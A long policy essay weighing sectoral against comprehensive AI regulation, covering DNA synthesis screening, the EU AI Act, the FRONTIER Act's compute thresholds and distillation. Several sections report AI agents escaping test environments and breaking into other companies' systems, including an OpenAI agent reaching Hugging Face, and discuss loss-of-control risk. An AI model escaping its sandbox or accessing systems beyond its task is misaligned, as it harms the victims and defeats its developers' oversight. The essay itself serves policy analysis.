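A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. In screening, software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before the DNA is made, and the supplier checks who the customer is.

For years American suppliers screened orders for synthetic nucleic acids voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first government guidance to 2010. Biden's Executive Order 14110 led to a screening requirement tied to federal research money, but in 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it, which left the rules uncertain. The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

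Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes the certification requirements. Suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of a DNA sequence, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

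A university that violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and is enforced entirely through federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI adds that a supplier with both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone but doesn't have to.

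Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can modify organisms without ordering a synthetic genome. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

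Screening software can probably handle pieces at the policy's minimum length. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look different. All four programs had recently been updated against AI redesign. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But the software can't help if a supplier doesn't run it or if the pieces are short enough to be exempt.

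Congress could close the largest gap by covering every buyer. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding screening rules. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The proposal has unusually wide support. The signatories of GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* include both the heads of the major AI companies and AI sceptics. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support it, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

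A national law would not cover foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade many of them to screen, much as exporters adopt a big customer's safety standards. Total coverage is still unlikely. According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, only just meeting both targets would leave about 28% of companies that might let a dangerous order through. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to stop attackers from finding out which companies these are.

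### A novice who wants a pathogen

Suppose a person with no scientific job asks a chatbot how to make a virus and then orders DNA for it. The supplier can stop the plan before any laboratory work begins. It has the sequence and the customer's name, and it doesn't need to know whether the idea came from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook. If it reports the order, the FBI can investigate under existing laws against biological weapons. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using AI models struggled with the practical work, and controls on materials make that work harder still.

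But this buyer has no federal grant, so the November policy doesn't require anyone to screen the order. The policy covers university scientists, whom their institutions already supervise, but not the lone amateur described in most warnings about AI and biology. Many suppliers would screen the order anyway, and the amateur might not know which ones wouldn't.

An AI developer might notice the danger before a supplier does, because a novice might ask its model alarming questions for weeks before placing an order. Each company would see only its own dealings with the novice. A rule for developers could add a second chance to catch the novice, unless the novice used a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

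### An AI-run attack on a power company

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to attack a regional electricity network, and it gets in through an unpatched remote-access system. Sectoral regulation of electricity is well developed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can enforce them with large fines. Once a company determines that it has suffered a reportable attack, it has one hour to notify CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre. In a declared grid emergency, the energy secretary can order protective measures. State regulators oversee most of the local lines that carry power to homes.

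These officials can act before or during an attack, and the information they need is on the company's own network. Knowing which model the criminals used might help an investigation, but engineers can isolate a substation without that information.

The grid standards are slower than the CISA directive. They give a company up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or adopt a plan for reducing the risk. A civilian agency may thus have three days to fix a public website while a power company has ten weeks to fix its control software. Some of the difference makes engineering sense, because a faulty update can itself cause a blackout. The best argument for sectoral regulation is that a regulator who knows the grid can judge how much time is reasonable. That regulator now has to decide whether ten weeks is still reasonable when AI can turn a published patch into a working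 attack much faster.

Coordination is a weaker point. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has no seat on the Super Intelligence Force, and that experts expect its absence to hamper work with infrastructure operators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on November 12 the task force discussed how to get those operators to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026) adds in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the law behind cyber information-sharing expires in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will have more reason to seek legal advice before warning each other.

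### An agent that escapes before release

The third case resembles OpenAI's accident in July. A developer is testing an unreleased model, and an agent running on it gets out of the test environment. The agent has not yet reached the systems of a hospital, bank or power station, so no sector regulator has authority over the incident. Sector regulators would not know about it either, because the developer holds the logs and CAISI sees unreleased models only by agreement.

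A regulator may gain authority once the agent reaches someone else's system, but only if that system belongs to its sector. Hugging Face has no equivalent of the energy commission. It had contained the attack eight days before OpenAI announced whose agent was responsible. In a faster or more damaging incident, a delay that long could leave other victims without a warning.

Laws about conduct also fit this case badly. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission. OpenAI's staff had told their models to solve a hacking test, but apparently nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. A victim could sue for negligence, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and does not require a laboratory to isolate its next test properly. Sectoral regulation cannot handle this case well unless frontier development becomes a sector with its own regulator,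 which is close to what supporters of a targeted statute want.

### What sector agencies need from developers

The gap matters in the other two cases as well, because defenders need warning. The partners in Project Glasswing got a head start only because Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do and held it back. If the company had released the model, CISA and the energy regulators would have learned of its abilities at the same time as everyone else, including attackers. Sector agencies have no power to require that warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a need for information, and their measures for resilience include transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. Similarly, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats general-purpose AI models as a subject for prevention alongside DNA screening.

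Advocates of the sectoral approach reply that supervising American developers does nothing about a capable foreign model, or about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They are largely right, and this is the best reason to fund patching and screening now, whatever Congress does about developers. A law that delays a dangerous American model for six months achieves little unless power companies use that time to patch their systems.

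American developers still need supervision, since the agents that escaped in 2026 came from their laboratories. But if an agent escapes from a laboratory in China, no American inspector will have checked the test environment, and the damage in the United States will depend on how well the networks it reaches can keep it out.

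## The case for comprehensive regulation

Supporters of comprehensive regulation would supervise both AI laboratories and power companies under one law. That law would also cover harms far short of catastrophe, such as biased hiring software, fraud and fake sexual images.

Supporters of comprehensive regulation point out that one general-purpose model may serve every sector. Suppose a bank uses a model to write to customers, a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, and a retailer uses it to sort job applications. If the model often invents facts, three regulators will each encounter the fault in their own sector, and none of them may have the power to make the developer fix it. A single comprehensive law can require the developer to fix the fault and to tell its business customers what the model does badly.

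Harms also overlap. A jailbreak that gets a model to write intrusion tools may also get it to write a fraudster's emails, and a company that monitors for one kind of misuse already has much of what it needs to monitor for the other. A law that covers only catastrophic harm has to set a threshold, which can look arbitrary, as with the FRONTIER Act's single-incident threshold.

Separate rules also leave gaps between them. Hugging Face had no sector regulator to turn to when OpenAI's agent broke in. A comprehensive law would assign a regulator to such cases by default.

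The moral part of the argument is that people are already losing jobs and loans because of faulty programs, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. Critics answer that existing law covers much of this harm. *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and Other Developments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that Connecticut's attorney general advised in February 2026 that the state's discrimination laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. But rejected applicants can hardly challenge a program's decision if they don't know a program was involved. This is a good reason for a disclosure law, but a weaker one for putting disclosure in the same statute as rules about pathogens.

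### How the EU AI Act classifies uses

The European Union's AI Act is the main working example of a comprehensive law. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies in stages. The European Commission (2025) describes the Act's approach as risk-based, meaning the rules for each use of AI depend on how much harm that use could do.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. It delayed the EU's rules for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions. The revised dates below come from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

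| Class | Example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | Ban | February 2025 for the original list; December 2, 2026 for this example and for child abuse material |
| **High-risk, used on its own** | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
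| **High-risk, built into a regulated product** | AI in a medical device | Much the same | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 |
| **Subject to transparency rules** | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content | August 2, 2026, with four more months for older systems to add machine-readable marks |
| **Everything else** | Spam filters | No specific duties | |

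The law applies to ordinary businesses as well as AI companies. A shop must put up a notice if its cameras read customers' emotions to choose which advertisements to show them. The law also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

These classes don't suit a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list all its uses in advance. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on such models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to adapt the Act to generative AI. The EU added a separate chapter for these models, with two levels of duty.

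The lower level, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, which must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
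- publish a summary of the content used in training.

The second of these duties is the best example of what a comprehensive law can add. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's model can't assess the risk of bias without knowing something about that model, and the law entitles it to ask. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

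A model falls into that upper level if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this test. That threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 would be above the European threshold and well below the American one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

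*Article 55*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives providers at this level four more duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", if the harm comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount, so a wave of medium-sized ransomware attacks could count. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law.

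### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the Act by some other adequate means.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

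The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, works roughly like this:

1. The company writes a safety framework, which must be in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. It defines tiers of risk, explains which risks the company will accept, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
2. The company identifies the model's systemic risks. CSET lists four that it must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
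3. It analyses each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
5. The company reports what it has done to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and keeps watching the model after release.

Incidents have separate deadlines, which the law firm BCLP gives as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would fall between the two.

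The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it would under the FRONTIER Act's framework requirement. But the Code requires the framework to be state of the art, and the AI Office can object if it isn't. The EU AI Act doesn't require an outside evaluation, as CSIS notes, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier.

This part of the Act looks much like a targeted statute. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Its duties apply to models rather than to particular uses, and most of its subjects also appear in the American bills. An American lawmaker could copy Article 55 and the safety chapter without adopting any of the Act's rules on job applications or shop cameras.

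### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, or have the provider withdraw the model. Unlike the emergency orders that the FRONTIER Act would allow, these powers don't depend on an imminent catastrophe.

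Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in Europe, found the Office's approach very cooperative until the grace period ended. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

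The July intrusion into Hugging Face was the first serious test of the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and notes that the company did disclose it to the AI Office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the United States did not require a report. Mandatory reporting is a real advantage of the European law, but Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post.

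By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test.

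On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has announced no fine under the chapter on general-purpose models, so nobody yet knows how strict it will be.

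### Research and national security

Any investigation will have to deal with the EU AI Act's research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the law covers agents that escape during tests.

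The Commission can reasonably argue that the law covers the development of models that a company sells. Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, so a provider that assesses them badly could break the law even if the accident happens in its own laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might take this view. The argument is harder to make for the prototype in the July intrusion, which OpenAI says it never meant to release. The agent in that intrusion also ran on a commercial model, but if the next one runs only on a prototype, the company may have no duty to report the incident. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) finds that systems built purely for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime. For these systems, a comprehensive law has much the same gap as sectoral regulation.

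The Act also excludes AI systems that governments or companies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exclusion is for national security uses of AI, so the Act can still cover other systems that endanger national security. For example, it exempts a targeting system built only for an army but covers a commercial chatbot that might help a terrorist make a weapon. It also covers a model that serves both soldiers and the public, at least for its civilian uses.

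Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, notes that national security, which the Act excludes, can be hard to separate from public security, which it does not exclude. A police counterterrorism unit might plausibly claim to be working on either.

The United States does not need to copy this exclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* bases it partly on the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states. Congress has no such limit and could write rules for the Pentagon's own use of AI. Including those rules would make a bill even broader, and probably harder to pass.

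### Which parts of the Act address the security risks?

Most of the Act has little to do with cyberattacks, pathogens or stolen models. Its labelling rules for deepfakes, for example, may help voters or fraud victims but won't stop an intruder. Its most relevant rules on uses cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure, which the Act treats as high-risk. These rules could prevent an accident caused by a power company's own software, but they don't affect an attacker's model. They won't apply until December 2027.

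The chapter on general-purpose models does nearly all the work:

| Danger | Most relevant rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | The Code requires an assessment of the model's offensive ability | Unpatched software at the target |
| **Chemical and biological weapons** | The Code requires an assessment of how far the model could help | Sales of DNA, chemicals and equipment |
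| **Models outside their developer's control** | The Code requires an assessment of loss of control, and Article 55 requires incident reports | Prototypes that never reach the market, if the research exemption covers them |
| **Theft of model weights** | Article 55 requires security for the model and its infrastructure | The weights of those same prototypes |
| **AI that speeds up AI research** | The Code requires forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers of risk | Article 55 has no express duty to report how fast research is accelerating |

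Other laws can fill the first two gaps, and the EU has separate cybersecurity legislation, so even a law as broad as the AI Act doesn't remove the need for sectoral rules. The gap for prototypes is more worrying because developers often use their most capable models internally before anybody else sees them.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

The broadest recent American proposal came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. On March 18, 2026, she released the 291-page "Trump America AI Act", which Faegre Drinker describes as an attempt at a comprehensive federal framework. Congress has not passed it. The draft would:

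- require federal safety evaluations of advanced AI;
- make large employers report changes to their workforce caused by AI;
- restrict training on copyrighted works, and require watermarks on AI-generated content;
- require independent audits for bias against political views and affiliations;
- create federal product liability for AI, so that people could sue over harm from a defective system;
- make online platforms protect children from harm by AI;
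- repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

It would also override conflicting state laws, except those that protect children more strongly.

Blackburn's draft is broad in a different way from European regulation. European regulators usually take bias in AI to mean discrimination by race, sex or disability, while the draft's audits check for political bias. People who want a comprehensive AI law in America can therefore disagree about most of its contents.

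The White House published its own recommendations two days later. It agreed with Blackburn about protecting children and creators, but it told Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing agencies would develop standards for their own sectors, and these would override state laws. The administration was thus willing to address a wide range of harms, as long as Congress left the work to sector regulators.

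Faegre Drinker thought Congress might pass Blackburn's draft as a package or use individual titles from it. The second seems more likely. With a package, a senator who wants safety evaluations but thinks repealing Section 230 would ruin small websites has to accept or reject both. A package can win votes, since a senator who cares little about frontier models may support it for the sake of musicians or children. But each added title brings its own organised opponents, and Section 230 and copyright have some of the best-funded lobbies in Washington.

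### Does a broad law take too long?

The EU's experience supports part of this objection. The Commission first gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the law, and the main high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. A broad law needs technical standards for many different products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission tied its proposed delay for high-risk systems to the readiness of those standards.

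Yet the delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Negotiators wrote the chapter on those models in 2023, and the Commission could enforce it three years later. The broad bill may even have helped, because lawmakers who became worried about ChatGPT already had a bill to amend. Congress has no comparable bill close to passage, so it would have to start with the slow work of developing one.

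In the United States, Obernolte and Trahan moved from the Great American AI Act draft to a narrower bill with only frontier rules, which suggests that experienced sponsors saw breadth as a burden. The narrower bill hasn't passed either, so this evidence is limited. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed while more modest ones became law, but that is mainly evidence about strictness, not breadth. California's S.B. 1047, for example, dealt only with severe harms from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

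### Would enforcement be too thin?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began. A year earlier, the leaders of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to carry out the whole Act. Lawfare cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

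The law's breadth only partly explains these low numbers. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses, so the AI Office's model testers don't have to check software used in hiring. The national authorities are even less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The Code's drafters attribute much of the AI Office's staff shortage to slow recruitment and low pay. They point out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out and paying far more than government usually does.

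Congress could divide the work in a similar way, with a specialist office overseeing frontier models and existing agencies overseeing AI in employment, lending and medicine. This division would protect the frontier office from distraction only if the office had its own budget. Otherwise, the far more numerous complaints about everyday harms could easily crowd out preparation for an event that has never happened.

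### Would a narrow law use up the political chance?

Supporters of a comprehensive law fear that Congress will act on AI only once. AI companies want uniform national rules, so legislators can offer them in exchange for obligations on bias, copyright and jobs. If Congress grants them in return for frontier safety rules alone, the companies have less reason to bargain over the other issues. Public attention may also move on once the president signs an AI safety law.

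Privacy law gives some support to the argument that passing a narrow law makes a broader one less likely. Congress passed a children's online privacy law in 1998 but no general consumer privacy law in the next 25 years. It is hard to know whether the narrow law contributed to this, since the disputes that blocked a general one, such as whether to override state laws, would have existed anyway. In drug regulation, a narrow law didn't prevent a stronger one, but the stronger one took 32 years. The federal law of 1906 dealt mainly with adulterated and mislabelled products. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe.

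How much a narrow federal law would set back other AI regulation depends largely on how far it limits the states. If Congress regulated only catastrophic risk but barred states from regulating AI at all, people harmed in other ways would lose the protection they have and get nothing in return. Neither version of the FRONTIER Act would do this. Under both, Colorado could keep its disclosure rules, and other states could go further on everyday harms while Congress debated broader regulation.

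## Can thresholds pick out the dangerous models?

A targeted law usually uses a threshold to identify the few developers it covers. A badly placed threshold does less damage in a comprehensive law, because a model below the top level still faces other rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no obligations. Even the bill's emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the commerce secretary couldn't use it against a dangerous model that took less computation to train.

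A threshold can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They want lawmakers to be able to change both the measure and the number when a threshold stops working. Lawmakers have four main measures to choose from.

| Threshold | When the developer knows it is covered | Main advantage | Main weakness |
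|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | Before training starts | Easy to calculate in advance | Only loosely related to danger |
| **Spending and revenue** | When it draws up its accounts | Picks out companies that can afford the duties | Misses dangerous models that were cheap to make |
| **Measured capability** | After testing | Measures the danger itself | Tests come late and can understate what a model can do |
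| **Designation by an agency** | When officials decide | Can cover a model that a formula misses | Depends on officials' knowledge and fairness |

### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are the weights the model uses to process each token, which may be a small share of its total. About two of the six operations go into making the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights.

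For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a little over a third of the American threshold. Suppose the developer uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. The FRONTIER Act counts later training by the developer, so the total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. Counting only the original run would be a serious mistake, since much of a current model's skill at coding and long tasks comes from later training.

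With 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning instead, the model would stay just under the threshold but would probably be about as dangerous. A developer that close to the threshold also has reason to argue about what counts, such as a failed run that it abandoned, and the bill doesn't settle that question. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives misprints the threshold as 10 times 26, or 260 operations, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors meant 10²⁶.

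The bill also covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised model trained on gene sequences could fall outside it, however large. Biden's 2023 order covered such models with a separate, much lower threshold for biological data.

### Cheaper training and a threshold that can only rise

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The analysis used more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023.

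If that pace continued, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Across the interval, the two-year figure ranges from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is only indirectly related to their ability in hacking or biology. It also predates the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so the current pace may be faster.

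The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a sixth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, yet V3 beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk changes so quickly.

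The FRONTIER Act would require the new under secretary to review its thresholds at least every two years, but would allow only increases. The sponsors' summary gives no reason, but the most likely one is that chips get cheaper, so many more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, perhaps for products well behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt those companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Allowing only increases also assures start-ups below the threshold that officials can't lower it to cover them without going back to Congress.

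If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can give serious help with a weapon, it can still do so three years later, when better models have made it mediocre. The risk is that by then another company may be able to produce a model with the same ability using a tenth of the computation, and the under secretary could do nothing about it.

This restriction seems at odds with the bill's own criteria. Under them, the under secretary is to choose the level that best separates dangerous developers from the rest, taking account of advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. It is also unclear whether the under secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

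Supporters of the bill have noticed the problem. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, wants the under secretary to be able to raise or lower the threshold, and Parshall, in *Congress moves at tech pace*, asks for a power to lower it. The Center for Data Innovation had urged the sponsors to add a "dynamic" mechanism to their June draft, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

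Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill, under which the energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace its 10²⁶ threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This protects companies from sudden changes but is probably too slow. A better compromise would let officials lower the threshold, but not below a minimum set by Congress, if they publish evidence that models below the current threshold have dangerous abilities.

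### Distillation

A developer can avoid much of the cost of training through distillation, which involves putting many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and training the developer's own model, the student, on the answers. Suppose a student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including answers from a teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention the teacher's computation.

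Congress could count the teacher model's computation toward the student's total, but there is no good way to do so. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 10 billion tokens from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would add only 4 × 10²¹ operations, a tiny fraction of the student's total. Counting the teacher's entire training run would put the student over the threshold, but it would do the same to every hobbyist's model trained on a chatbot's answers.

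NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have distilled American models since at least late 2024, extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The US agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5.

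The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but they object to how these companies used it and call it the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement. The advisory doesn't include the evidence for this conclusion, and at least one detail can't be right as written. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's campaign for its V3 and R1 models took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models listed as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025.

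Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of V3's training data, but a small number of well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning, so the number of tokens doesn't show how much distillation helped either. The advisory is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but weaker evidence of how much these companies would have achieved without it.

It is also uncertain how much of a teacher's dangerous ability passes to the student. The advisory mostly lists ordinary skills, such as software engineering, mathematics and customer service. The teacher's refusals should also keep the worst material out of its answers. But Mythos Preview became good at hacking largely because it became good at coding, and the same could happen to a student. The student's developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than the teacher had.

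An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the model it names. This would stop a company from evading an order by distilling its own suspended model. It would do little to stop rivals from distilling that model, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A rival that secretly copies the model probably would not count as acting together with the developer.

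A targeted law could do more by requiring the teacher model's developer to guard against distillation. The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. A law for large developers already covers most of the companies that would have to do this.

### Computation at use

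A model can also solve harder problems, without any change to its weights, if its user uses more computation to let it reason for longer or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold: using heavy computation when the model is run, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

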